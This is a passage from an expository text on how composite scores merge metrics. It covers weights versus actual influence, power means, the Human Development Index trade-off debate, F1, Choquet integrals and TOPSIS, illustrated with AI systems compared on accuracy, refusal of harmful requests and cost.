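| Human Development Index: GDP per head | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| University ranking: survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| University ranking: survey of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| University ranking: staff–student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
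| University ranking: citations | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| University ranking: international staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| University ranking: international students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

In the Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of life expectancy's weight but about the same influence. The four indicators were so strongly correlated, at 0.70 to 0.81, that each ranked countries in much the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, the staff–student ratio was the main measure of teaching, but it had less than half the influence its weight suggests. The two opinion surveys had 50% of the weight and 61% of the influence. The rival Shanghai ranking gave its six indicators weights of 10% or 20%, but their shares of influence ranged only from 14% to 19%.

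The same analysis found that weights matched influence much better in the 2010 Human Development Index, which weighted health, education and income equally. Their correlation ratios were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. The worst mismatch was in the Sustainable Society Index, where two groups of indicators had equal weights, but negative correlations between the groups left one with only about 9% of the other's influence.

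These comparisons somewhat overstate the mismatch when weights are unequal. Variance depends on the square of a weight, so if two standardised, uncorrelated metrics have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the first has four times the influence of the second. A publisher who expected it to have twice the influence would see a discrepancy even though nothing is wrong with the data. Squaring does not explain the result for enrolment, however, because it would have made enrolment's influence smaller than its weight suggests.

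### Influence can run in the wrong direction

A large correlation ratio doesn't show whether a metric raises or lowers scores. In the baseline result, refusals have a correlation of −0.90 with the composite score, so systems that refuse more harmful requests tend to score worse. The squared value, 0.81, looks like strong influence but drops the minus sign. A publisher who advertised this score as one-third safety would mislead readers.

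An older measure, the "effective weight", shows the direction of each metric's influence. Paruolo and colleagues trace it to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968. It is the covariance of the weighted metric with the composite, divided by the variance of the composite. In the baseline, the effective weights are 93% for accuracy, −86% for refusals and 93% for cost, which add up to 100%. Paruolo and colleagues reject the measure because a share of the variance can't be negative. As a warning to readers, though, the minus sign is more useful than the 0.81.

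Despite the negative correlation, A's score would rise at the rate set by the weight if its developer raised its refusal rate and changed nothing else. Effective influence can differ from the nominal weight without any mistake, because it describes what separates the systems on the list rather than what happens when one of them changes. If every system refused between 98% and 99% of harmful requests, refusals would have little influence on a score with fixed goalposts because the systems would hardly differ in this respect, even if the buyer cared about refusals more than anything else.

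So a mismatch is a fault only if the publisher has promised a particular influence, as the dean did. It is not a reason to change weights that a buyer derived from trade-offs.

### Why new weights often can't restore the intended influence

The dean can give all three indicators the same influence by setting the weight of publications to 46% and the other two weights to 27% each. The covariances with the index are then 0.46 for publications and 0.27 × 1.7 = 0.46 for each of the others. But one standard deviation of publications now makes up for 1.7 standard deviations of teaching, a trade-off that the dean may not want.

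Other targets can't be reached without a negative weight. Suppose the dean wants teaching to have three times the influence of office work. Lowering the weight on office work helps, but even at zero, office work would have 0.7² = 49% of teaching's influence, because people who teach well also tend to score well on office work. Reducing that to one third would take a negative weight, which would make staff lose points for holding office hours.

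Paruolo and colleagues derive a general formula for the weights that give each metric its target influence. For metrics with covariance matrix Σ, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹g, where each metric's entry in g is its standard deviation times the square root of its target influence. Only one set of weights summing to 1 meets any given targets, so if that set includes a negative weight, no set of positive weights will work. They applied the formula to five indices, assuming linear relationships, and found that four needed negative weights, including the 2009 Human Development Index and both university rankings. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which could have reached its targets by raising the weight of one group of indicators from 29% to 41% and cutting that of another from 29% to 16%.

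Equal influence isn't always useful, either. In the running example, CRITIC's weights of 25%, 50% and 25% happen to give all three metrics the same squared correlation with the score, but its value is only 0.013 because gains on some metrics almost cancel losses on others.

Paruolo and colleagues suggest four responses for builders:

- publish the influence of each metric and stop describing the weights as importance
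- keep metrics that conflict strongly out of a single index
- choose a formula that allows less compensation, such as a voting rule
- search for the weights that come closest to the intended influence.

*Weights and importance in composite indicators (2017)* provides more tools for builders and users to explore the effects of their weights. The first response is the easiest for an AI leaderboard, which already has all the data and usually has enough systems to calculate the figures.

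### Weights fitted to an outcome

Data can measure how much each metric matters to a buyer if they include an outcome the buyer cares about. For example, a company that has used many AI systems might know how many customer complaints each one caused. A regression would then find the weights that best predict complaints from accuracy, refusals and other metrics. Each weight would estimate how the number of complaints changes when its metric improves and the others stay the same.

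Fitting weights this way takes far more data than a typical comparison provides. Three systems are too few to fit three weights and a constant. In the running example, the scaled values for accuracy and cost are also identical, so a regression could divide the weight between them in any way and fit equally well. The weights also depend on the outcome used to fit them. If customers rarely complain about leaked personal data, a score fitted to complaints will hardly penalise leaks.

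Bang and colleagues propose a method called UniScore for grading texts such as product reviews. It works as follows:

1. Collect texts with an outcome, such as the number of readers who voted a review helpful, and select a group with very high values and one with very low values.
2. Have a small language model grade each text from 1 to 5 on each criterion.
3. For each criterion, compare the distribution of grades in the two groups. The Jensen-Shannon distance between them, d, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
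4. Convert the distances into AHP comparisons. If criterion i has the larger distance, its importance relative to criterion j is 1 + 8(dᵢ − dⱼ).
5. Calculate the AHP weights, and make a weight negative if the low group has the higher average grade.

For example, distances of 0.50 and 0.25 give a comparison value of 3, labeled "moderately more important" in AHP. Here the label means only that one criterion separates the two groups better than the other.

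The results are mixed, although Bang and colleagues write that UniScore beats every alternative on every dataset and measure. On Amazon reviews of software, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.430 with helpful votes, against 0.376 for linear regression and 0.408 for a neural network, but its ordinary (Pearson) correlation was lower than regression's, 0.194 against 0.215. On news summaries, the neural network had a slightly higher rank correlation than UniScore, 0.178 against 0.177. On tweets that annotators labelled as depressive or not, UniScore had the best F1 score (a balance of missed cases against false alarms) but classified fewer tweets correctly than regression, 76.8% against 78.4%.

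The weights for the Amazon reviews show the difference between predicting an outcome and valuing a quality:

| Criterion | UniScore | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sentiment | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Expertise | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Specific detail | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Consistency | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Length | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Bang and colleagues consider regression's negative weights on expertise and detail implausible. The weights are probably negative because longer reviews tend to contain more of both, which leaves little for them to predict once regression has accounted for length. UniScore examines each criterion separately and doesn't correct for this overlap. Its weights aren't entirely plausible either, since a review gains points by contradicting itself. Both methods give length the largest weight. That may predict votes well, but a website that ranked reviews this way would encourage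 people to pad them.

### A composite that did worse than one of its parts

An outcome can also be used to test weights chosen by judgement. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, for networks in which independent operators run language models and are rewarded for the quality of the answers. Their default score combines six dimensions: semantic quality (how well an answer preserves the intended meaning, 25%), structure (20%), fit to the query (15%), agreement among automatic evaluators (15%), the model's reputation (15%) and its cost-efficiency (10%).

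They compared this composite score with a reference signal of quality on 2,000 answers to questions and summarisation tasks. The composite had a Pearson correlation of 0.513 with the reference, while the best single evaluator reached 0.754. The composite did worse because it included two dimensions that sound sensible but correlated negatively with the reference, namely fit with the query (−0.437) and agreement among evaluators (−0.384). Both tended to raise the scores of worse answers.

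| Version of the composite | Pearson correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Default weights | 0.513 |
| Equal weights | 0.447 |
| More weight on reputation and cost-efficiency | 0.502 |
| Without reputation and cost-efficiency | 0.341 |
| Without agreement | 0.626 |
| Without fit with the query | 0.677 |
| Semantic quality only | 0.733 |
| Without agreement or fit with the query | 0.760 |

Equal weights made things worse because they raised the share of the two harmful dimensions from 30% to 33% and lowered the share of semantic quality. Dawes's case for equal weights requires predictors that point in the right direction, and these two dimensions did not. CRITIC would be a poor remedy because it gives extra weight to columns that disagree with the rest.

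Removing both dimensions raised the correlation to 0.760, slightly above the single evaluator's 0.754, but the evaluator still had a slightly higher rank correlation, 0.806 to 0.800. Tian and colleagues also seem to have picked the dimensions to remove using the same data on which they report the improvement, so the lead might not hold on new answers.

The two dimensions were harmful on questions but not on summaries. Fit with the query had a correlation with the reference of −0.571 on questions and 0.102 on summaries. For agreement, the correlations were −0.553 and 0.188. Dropping both dimensions raised the composite's correlation from 0.742 to 0.893 on questions and barely changed it on summaries, from 0.443 to 0.438. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend separate weights for each type of task and regular checks on recent data. A network that does this should choose the weights on one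 set of answers and test them on another.

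## Choosing the formula that merges the metrics

Almost all the scores so far have been weighted sums, in which a given gain on one metric always makes up for the same loss on another. The total can therefore hide large differences between metrics. The OECD compares two imaginary countries on four indicators, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1, the other with 6, 6, 6 and 6. Their averages are equal, but life in the two countries would be very different. Real countries can also get similar scores with different strengths. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, for example, countries with low human development get 0.62 on a new index of people's relationship with nature, and those with very high human development get 0.61.

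Other formulas allow less compensation. To compare them on the running example, suppose the goalposts are 50% and 100% for accuracy, 60% and 100% for refusals, and $2.00 and $0 for cost.

| System | Accuracy | Refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.40 |

### From the average to the minimum

Four common formulas belong to one family, the power means. For scaled values x₁ to xₙ and weights that sum to 1, the power mean is

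(w₁ × x₁ᵖ + … + wₙ × xₙᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the weighted arithmetic mean, which is another name for the weighted sum. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, or 1 divided by the weighted average of 1/x. The formula has no value at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean,

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ,

which Lorenz and colleagues list under the name "weighted product method". As p falls far below zero, the result approaches the lowest of the values, whatever the weights.

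Lowering p reduces a system's score unless the system has the same value in every column. The next table uses equal weights, and its last column shows how many harmful requests A would have to refuse to tie with B.

| Formula | p | A | B | C | Refusal rate at which A ties with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.650 | 0.628 | 0.492 | 67.4% |
| Geometric mean | 0 (limit) | 0.565 | 0.626 | 0.412 | 73.6% |
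| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.472 | 0.623 | 0.347 | 76.3% |
| Minimum | −∞ (limit) | 0.250 | 0.560 | 0.200 | 82.4% |

A refuses 70%, so it scores higher than B under the arithmetic mean but lower under the other three. The lead changes at a p of about 0.71. B's values are so even that its first three scores hardly differ.

The geometric mean still allows a good deal of compensation, and the OECD describes it as an in-between solution. A system with A's refusal rate would score 0.630 and beat B if it were perfectly accurate and free. Under the harmonic mean, it would score 0.500 and lose. So on a scale that stops at 1, the harmonic mean can work much like a hard limit, although no one has chosen a threshold.

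The minimum allows no compensation, but it ignores everything except each system's worst column. A system with 0.56 in all three columns would tie with B, even though B dominates it. Which column is worst also depends on the goalposts. Accuracy is B's lowest value when the accuracy scale starts at 50%, but if the scale started at 0%, B would score 0.78 on accuracy and refusals would be its lowest value.

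### Trade-off rates that depend on the system

If a system's accuracy changes by d₁ and its refusals by d₂, the arithmetic mean with weights w₁ and w₂ stays the same when w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = 0. One scaled unit of refusals is therefore always worth w₂/w₁ scaled units of accuracy.

For the geometric mean, it is easier to work with the logarithm of the score, which is w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ and so on. A small change d in x changes ln x by about d/x. The score therefore stays the same if w₁d₁/x₁ + w₂d₂/x₂ = 0, and one unit of refusals is worth

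(w₂/w₁) × (x₁/x₂)

units of accuracy. The lower a system's refusals are relative to its accuracy, the more an extra unit of refusals is worth. For other power means, the second factor is (x₁/x₂) raised to the power 1 − p.

The following table converts the rates back to the original units, with equal weights.

| Formula and system | One point of refusals in points of accuracy | One point of refusals in cost per task |
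|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, any system | 1.25 | 5 cents |
| Geometric mean, at A | 4.00 | 18 cents |
| Geometric mean, at B | 1.12 | 5.6 cents |
| Geometric mean, at C | 0.29 | 2.3 cents |

These rates also determine what a developer gains by improving a system. In the OECD's example, raising one of the low indicators from 1 to 2 increases the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while raising an indicator from 6 to 7 increases the second country's by only 4%. Under the arithmetic mean, both countries would gain the same 0.25. The OECD sees this as an argument for the geometric mean, because it gives countries a reason to work on their weaknesses.

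If each harmful answer does about the same damage, raising the refusal rate from 70% to 71% prevents as much harm as raising it from 94% to 95%, so both improvements should add the same amount to the score. The geometric mean gives more credit for the first improvement. This fits a buyer for whom that improvement is worth more, for example because a system that often complies with harmful requests attracts people who want to misuse it.

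Weights also have a different meaning in a geometric mean. A 1% increase in x₁ (for example, from 0.500 to 0.505) raises the score by about w₁%. Swing weights don't carry over, because the swing method starts from a system with the worst value in every column. If those worst values are 0, improving only one column leaves the geometric mean at 0.

### The independence that these formulas assume

A weighted sum also requires that the trade-off rate between any two metrics does not depend on the values of the other metrics. Decision theorists call this preferential independence, and the OECD calls it "a very strong condition". Its example is sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone, which together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects.

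Preferences about AI systems can also violate the condition. If a system is cheap, a buyer may be able to run it five times on each task and take the majority answer. Accuracy on a single run then matters less, so the system's cost affects how many points of accuracy the buyer would give up for a one-point improvement in refusals.

Switching to a geometric or harmonic mean doesn't solve this problem, because the trade-off rate between accuracy and refusals still depends only on the values of those two metrics and not on cost. A geometric mean ranks systems exactly as an arithmetic mean of logarithms would. An evaluator who thinks low values deserve extra weight on only one metric can therefore keep the weighted sum and use a nonlinear scale for that metric.

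### Zeros and where the scale starts

On the baseline scale, A scores 0 on refusals and C scores 0 on both accuracy and cost. Their geometric means are both 0 for any positive weights, so A and C now tie, and B wins with 0.600.

This happens because the geometric mean is combined with min-max scaling over the observed systems, which always gives a 0 to the worst system in each column. A system that is last on any metric therefore gets a total score of 0, as if it had failed a hard limit. The result also depends on which other systems are compared. If the dominated system D from the section on scaling is added, C no longer has the worst accuracy or the worst cost, and its score rises from 0 to 0.585.

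Some builders add a small constant to remove the zeros. UNDP, for example, adds one year to everyone's total schooling when it uses a geometric mean to measure inequality in schooling. In the baseline, adding 0.01 to every scaled value gives A a score of 0.217, while adding 0.1 gives it 0.495, so A's score then depends mostly on the size of the constant.

The lower goalpost matters a great deal even when no score is zero. With the earlier goalposts of 0% and 100% for accuracy and refusals, A wins under the geometric mean too, by 0.828 to B's 0.774, because a refusal rate of 70% is no longer close to the bottom of the scale. The geometric mean may therefore do very little to penalize weak safety results unless the publisher starts the scale near the worst acceptable value.

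The upper goalpost has no effect on a ranking by geometric mean if the values aren't capped. Moving it multiplies the whole column by a constant, which changes every system's score by the same percentage. In a weighted sum, the goalposts affect the ranking only through the distance between them (see the section on scaling).

### Ratios to a reference machine

Computer engineers had a practical reason to want a formula unaffected by such multiplications. They often report how long a computer takes to run a program relative to an arbitrarily chosen reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

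Two computers and two programs are enough to show the problem.

| | First program | Second program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer M | 1 second | 1,000 seconds | 1,001 seconds |
| Computer N | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 110 seconds |

If M is the reference, N's ratios are 10 and 0.1. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so N appears to take about five times as long. If N is the reference, M's ratios are 0.1 and 10, so M appears to take about five times as long. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the computers score equally.

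But N finishes the two programs 9.1 times faster than M. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, uses a case like this to argue against the geometric mean. M and N would take equally long only if the user ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. With three or more computers, generally no mix of programs would produce the results the geometric mean predicts. The supplement's preferred solution is to weight each program by how often people run it.

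That advice suits any metric whose values add up to a meaningful total. A company that knows its mix of tasks can calculate its total bill for each AI system, so it doesn't need a geometric mean of relative costs. Fleming and Wallace's method is easier to justify when the results have no meaningful total, as with speed on one test and accuracy on another.

The arithmetic mean of ratios is still in use. *Metriq* (2026), a platform for benchmarking quantum computers, scales each result relative to a baseline device and then takes a weighted sum. A different baseline could change the devices' ranking, unless the weights changed to compensate.

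### The Human Development Index since 2010

The best-known change of formula took place in 2010, when UNDP stopped adding the three parts of the Human Development Index and started multiplying them:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

UNDP switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean because it no longer wanted to treat the parts as perfect substitutes. For many countries, the change makes little difference to the score. Benin's values of 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550 have a geometric mean of 0.515 and an arithmetic mean of 0.525. UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean within education, where it averages the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect. It considers perfect substitution reasonable there because many countries whose adults had little schooling are working hard to get every child into school.

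Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs implied by the new formula, a geometric mean. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income per person would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore raise the country's score. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

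The current goalposts (20 and 85 years for health and, on a logarithmic scale, $100 and $75,000 for income) can show where such figures come from. Setting the effect of one year of life equal to the effect of some extra income gives these values for the year:

- arithmetic mean: income × ln(750)/65
- geometric mean: income × ln(income/100)/(life expectancy − 20).

Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth about 10% of income per head in every country. For Benin, that is about $390, compared with about $340, or 9% of income, under the geometric mean. Under the geometric mean, the value of a year of life approaches 0 as income approaches the lower goalpost, because ln(income/100) approaches 0. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the lower goalpost in the 2010 edition.

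Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied on its behalf in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the index measures people's capabilities (what they are able to do and be), not what a society values. In his view, the large differences in the trade-offs show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. He also pointed out that the new formula lowered Africa's average only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

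Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that perfect substitution is itself a claim about trade-offs, so one cannot object to it and also dismiss the trade-offs. He seems right. Rodríguez's point about income can explain why a year of life is worth more dollars in a rich country, but the arithmetic mean of the same logarithmic scale has that property too. His point doesn't explain why a year of life is also worth a smaller percentage of income in poor countries, which results from the new formula. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found the opposite problem with schooling, which the new index values at many times its economic return.

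Ravallion accepted that perfect substitution was a weakness and proposed using Chakravarty's index instead. It raises each scaled value to a power r between 0 and 1 and averages the results. It therefore ranks countries as a power mean with p = r would, which lies between the geometric and arithmetic means. However, Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produce less sensible rankings. Anyone building a combined score should check both the trade-offs and the rankings before adopting a formula.

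### The F1 score

Many AI evaluations already contain a harmonic mean. The F1 score summarises how well a classifier finds cases of some kind, such as harmful requests. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful, recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low when either one is low, so a filter can't get a high score by maximizing only one of them. For example, if 1% of requests are harmful, a filter that flags every request has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The arithmetic mean of the two is 0.505, but F1 is only about 0.02.

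Critics object to the way F1 trades precision against recall. David Hand and Peter Christen showed in 2018 that F1 is also an arithmetic mean of the two, with weights that depend on the classifier. If the test contains n harmful requests and the filter flags m requests, the weight on recall is n/(n + m). Take two filters and a test with 100 harmful requests among many harmless ones:

| | Cautious filter | Eager filter |
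|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 50 | 300 |
| Harmful requests among them | 45 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Implied weight on recall | 67% | 25% |

F1 thus weights recall at 67% for the cautious filter and 25% for the eager one, although their users presumably care equally about missed requests with either filter. The cautious filter misses 55 harmful requests and raises 5 false alarms, while the eager one misses 10 and raises 210. The eager filter is better, despite its lower F1, if a miss does more than about 4.6 times as much damage as a false alarm.

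A variant called Fβ lets the evaluator give recall more weight. With β = 2, the eager filter scores 0.643 and the cautious one 0.500. An evaluator who knows roughly how much harm each kind of error does can instead add up the harm.

Another common complaint is that F1 ignores the harmless requests that a filter correctly lets through. The eager filter's F1 would be the same whether its 210 false alarms came from 1,000 harmless requests or from 100,000, even though it would block 21% of harmless requests in the first case and 0.21% in the second.

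### Systems that no weights can select

A weighted sum also can't rank some undominated options first, whatever the weights. On the baseline scale, A's values are 1, 0 and 1, C's are 0, 1 and 0, and B has 0.6 in every column. If B instead had 0.45 in every column (an accuracy of 73.5%, a refusal rate of 81.25% and a cost of $0.75), neither A nor C would dominate it, because each has a 0 somewhere. But with weights that sum to 1, B would always score 0.45, while A's and C's scores would add up to 1, so at least one of them would score 0.5 or more.

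Yet this weaker B can never win under a weighted sum. If w is the weight on refusals, A scores 1 − w and C scores w, so one of them always scores at least 0.5, while B always scores 0.45. A buyer who tried every set of weights would never see B in first place and might conclude that it has nothing to offer. B would rank first under the minimum, with 0.45 against 0 for both A and C, and also under the geometric mean.

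Sometimes it is right to reject such a system, as the weighted sum does. A buyer who can randomly send half the requests to A and half to C gets an average accuracy of 75%, a refusal rate of 82.5% and a cost of $0.70 per task. This mixture is better than the weaker B on every metric, and a company that uses a router could set it up fairly easily. But the mixture is no substitute for B if the buyer has to choose a single system, or if half the users would then be talking to a system that complies with 30% of harmful requests.

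### Metrics that interact

The Choquet integral can penalize a low score on one metric more than a weighted sum does, but less than the minimum does. It gives a weight to every set of metrics as well as to each single metric, so two metrics together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

Suppose a buyer considers only accuracy and refusals, and gives each a weight of 0.3 on its own but 1 to the pair. A system that does well on just one of them is then of limited use to this buyer. To score A on the new goalposts, one works upwards from its lowest value:

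1. A reaches 0.25 on both metrics, and the pair has a weight of 1, which gives 0.25.
2. From 0.25 to 0.80, only accuracy continues. That adds 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165.
3. The total is 0.415.

With two metrics that complement each other in this way, the same calculation can be written as

0.3 × accuracy + 0.3 × refusals + 0.4 × the lower of the two.

If the metrics are instead partial substitutes, so that doing well on one is nearly enough, each might have a weight of 0.7 on its own. The last term then becomes 0.4 times the higher of the two scores.

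| Relationship between the metrics | Weight of each alone | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.593 | 0.538 |
| Complements | 0.3 | 0.415 | 0.580 | 0.403 |
| Substitutes | 0.7 | 0.635 | 0.606 | 0.673 |

The two metrics are equally important in every row, but C wins if they are substitutes and B wins otherwise. Treating accuracy and refusals as substitutes would be odd, since a correct answer to one user doesn't make up for helping another do harm. Substitution would make more sense for two tests of the same skill. The weaker B from the baseline would also win under the complementary version, with 0.45 against 0.3 for A and C.

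*BACQ* (Barbaresco, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the Choquet integral to compare quantum computers. The French project plans to merge results from optimisation, linear equations, physics simulation and prime factorisation with a tool named MYRIAD-Q. The paper rejects the weighted sum because that formula treats its inputs as independent. Its version of the Choquet integral allows interactions between pairs of metrics but not larger groups, which keeps the number of judgements manageable. The number of pairs still grows quickly, as it does in AHP, so the tool arranges the metrics in a tree and merges a few at a time.

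To find the weights, an analyst asks experts to compare imaginary machines that are good at one task, at two, or at none. The experts rate how strongly they prefer one machine to another, from "very weak" to "extreme", and rate differences within a single metric the same way. On the Q-score, for example, which measures the largest optimisation problem a machine can handle, the steps between scores of 0, 17, 70, 140 and 1,000 get strengths of 2, 4, 4 and 5. A score of 140 therefore has a scaled value of (2 + 4 + 4)/15 = 0.667. As with AHP, the result depends on how the analyst turns words into numbers. If "very strong" counted as 8 instead of 5, the value would be 0.556.

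Barbaresco and colleagues illustrate the merging step with Q-scores on two optimisation problems, MaxCut and MaxClique. They treat the two scores as partial substitutes because a machine that is good at one problem is usually good at the other. But the formula should reflect what users need, and someone who has to solve both kinds of problem gains nothing from a bonus for the better score, however closely the two scores usually agree. The example also doesn't test the formula, because one machine scores 140 and 110 and the other scores 70 on both, so a weighted sum would have ranked them in the same order.

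## Ranking by closeness to an ideal

The formulas so far add or multiply each system's metric values. Another family ranks systems by their distance from the ideal point, an imaginary system with the best value in every column. If that system existed, it would dominate A, B and C, and nobody would need weights. Since it doesn't, the evaluator looks for the real system nearest to it. The result depends on the scale of each metric and the distance measure, and changing either can switch first place between A and B.

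### Compromise programming

Compromise programming is the general method of choosing the alternative closest to the ideal point. It starts with each system's shortfall on each metric,

d = (best value − system's value) / (best value − worst value),

which is 0 for the best system in the column and 1 for the worst. On the baseline scale, the shortfall is 1 minus the scaled value. The distance, called an Lₚ metric, is then

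Lₚ = [(w₁d₁)ᵖ + (w₂d₂)ᵖ + … + (wₙdₙ)ᵖ]^(1/p),

where p is a number from 1 to infinity. With equal weights, the distances are:

| System | Shortfalls on accuracy, refusals and cost | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.231 | 0.133 |
| C | 1, 0, 1 | 0.667 | 0.471 | 0.333 |

With p = 1, the distance is the total weighted shortfall. This equals 1 minus the weighted average, so the ranking matches the baseline and A wins. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, which squares each shortfall and so penalises one large gap more than several small ones, and B wins. As p goes to infinity, only the largest weighted shortfall counts, and B wins by more. B overtakes A at a p of about 1.2.

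In Yu's original problem, each column held one person's utility instead of a metric, and *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* calls the distance from the utopia point "group regret". In *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, Freimer and Yu (1976) showed that, for two people, a small p emphasises the group's total utility and a larger p gives more weight to individual regrets. They also used an example to show that such a pattern is almost impossible to obtain for more than two people.

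Few buyers could say which value of p they want, so analysts often compute the results for p = 1 and p = ∞ and look between them. This assumes that the best choice is very unlikely to lie outside that range, an assumption that Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues describe as common in *Geometric compromise programming*. Here that range leaves A and B. C is never closer to the ideal than A, whatever the value of p.

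A p above 1 can select systems that no weighted sum would. The weaker B from the previous section, with 0.45 in every column, could never win under a weighted sum, but with p = 2 and equal weights its distance is 0.318, so it beats A. *Compromise Solutions in Multicriteria Combinatorial Optimization* (Büsing, Goetzmann and Matuschke, 2011) proves that once p is large enough, every member of the Pareto set comes first under some set of weights. For three metrics recorded as whole numbers between −100 and 100, the proof requires a p above about 220.

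At p = ∞, a dominated system can tie for first place, as it can under the minimum, but this cannot happen when p is finite.

### TOPSIS

TOPSIS, the "technique for order preference by similarity to an ideal solution", uses straight-line distance but measures it from two points. Opricovic and Tzeng give these steps:

1. Apply vector normalisation to each column, leaving costs as costs.
2. Multiply each value by its column's weight.
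3. Take the best weighted value in each column to form the ideal point, and the worst to form the negative-ideal point.
4. Calculate each system's straight-line distance to the ideal, D⁺, and to the negative-ideal, D⁻. Each is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the columns.
5. Rank the systems by closeness = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻), where higher is better.

With equal weights, the three systems get:

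| System | Weighted accuracy | Weighted refusals | Weighted cost | D⁺ | D⁻ | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.225 | 0.160 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.257 | 0.818 |
| B | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.218 | 0.295 | 0.257 | 0.057 | 0.182 |

A ranks first by a wide margin with vector normalisation. With min-max scaling and no other change, B ranks first with 0.600, followed by A with 0.586 and C with 0.414.

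The difference comes from cost. Vector normalisation preserves ratios, and C costs six times as much as A, so weighted cost runs from 0.049 to 0.295. That range is more than three times the range for accuracy and more than four times the range for refusals.

Squaring the differences in step 4 gives cost even more influence. Cost accounts for 65% of the sum of the three ranges, but 87% of the squared distance between the ideal and the negative-ideal. System A ranks first because it is the cheapest. Min-max scaling gives all three columns the same range.

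B's closeness is 0.600 both times because B lies 60% of the way from the worst value to the best in every column. Its closeness would be the same under any weights.

### What the closeness score rewards

On a scale from 0 to 1 with equal weights, closeness depends on only two properties of a system: the mean m of its scaled values and their standard deviation s. Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski (2023), in *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*, prove this with Pythagoras's theorem. Perfectly even systems lie on the straight line between the two reference points. Any other system lies off that line, level with the even system that has the same mean, and s measures how far off. Apart from a constant that cancels, the distances are

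D⁺ = √((1 − m)² + s²) and D⁻ = √(m² + s²).

TOPSIS is therefore a weighted average with an adjustment for unevenness. Szczęch and Susmaga (2025) point out in *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* that unevenness lowers the closeness when the mean is above 0.5 and raises it when the mean is below 0.5. A's mean of 0.667 becomes a closeness of 0.586, while C's mean of 0.333 becomes 0.414.

This can produce odd results. Suppose a fourth system has 0.4 in every column, which means 72% accuracy, 80% refusals and a cost of $0.80. Its mean is higher than C's, its values are more even, and it is closer to the ideal, at a distance of 1.04 against 1.41. But its closeness score is only 0.400, and C ranks above it because C is farther from the negative-ideal, at 1.00 against 0.69.

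Opricovic and Tzeng's main criticism of TOPSIS is that the top system is not always the one closest to the ideal, and that the formula combines the two distances without weighting them by importance. They regard closeness to the ideal as the natural aim, and avoiding the negative-ideal as a goal only in particular situations. A cautious buyer might disagree, but D⁻ gives that buyer little protection against a poor result on a single metric. System A has the worst refusal rate of the three systems but is still the farthest from the negative-ideal, because it does so well on accuracy and cost.

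An evaluator can instead rank by D⁺ alone, in which case the even system beats C. Susmaga and colleagues treat this as a legitimate variant. Other researchers have added weights for the two distances. Szczęch and Susmaga add a parameter that controls the effect of unevenness, and at one extreme their version becomes an ordinary weighted average. Both the weights and the parameter are extra numbers the user has to choose.

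TOPSIS scores also depend on how the evaluator groups the metrics. Suppose the evaluator first averages accuracy and cost on the baseline scale and gives the combined column a weight of two thirds. This would not change a weighted sum, but in TOPSIS it raises A's closeness from 0.586 to 0.667, which puts A ahead of B. The score rises because TOPSIS treats separate metrics as perpendicular axes, so two advantages of one third each give a distance of only 0.47, while a single advantage of two thirds gives a distance of 0.67.

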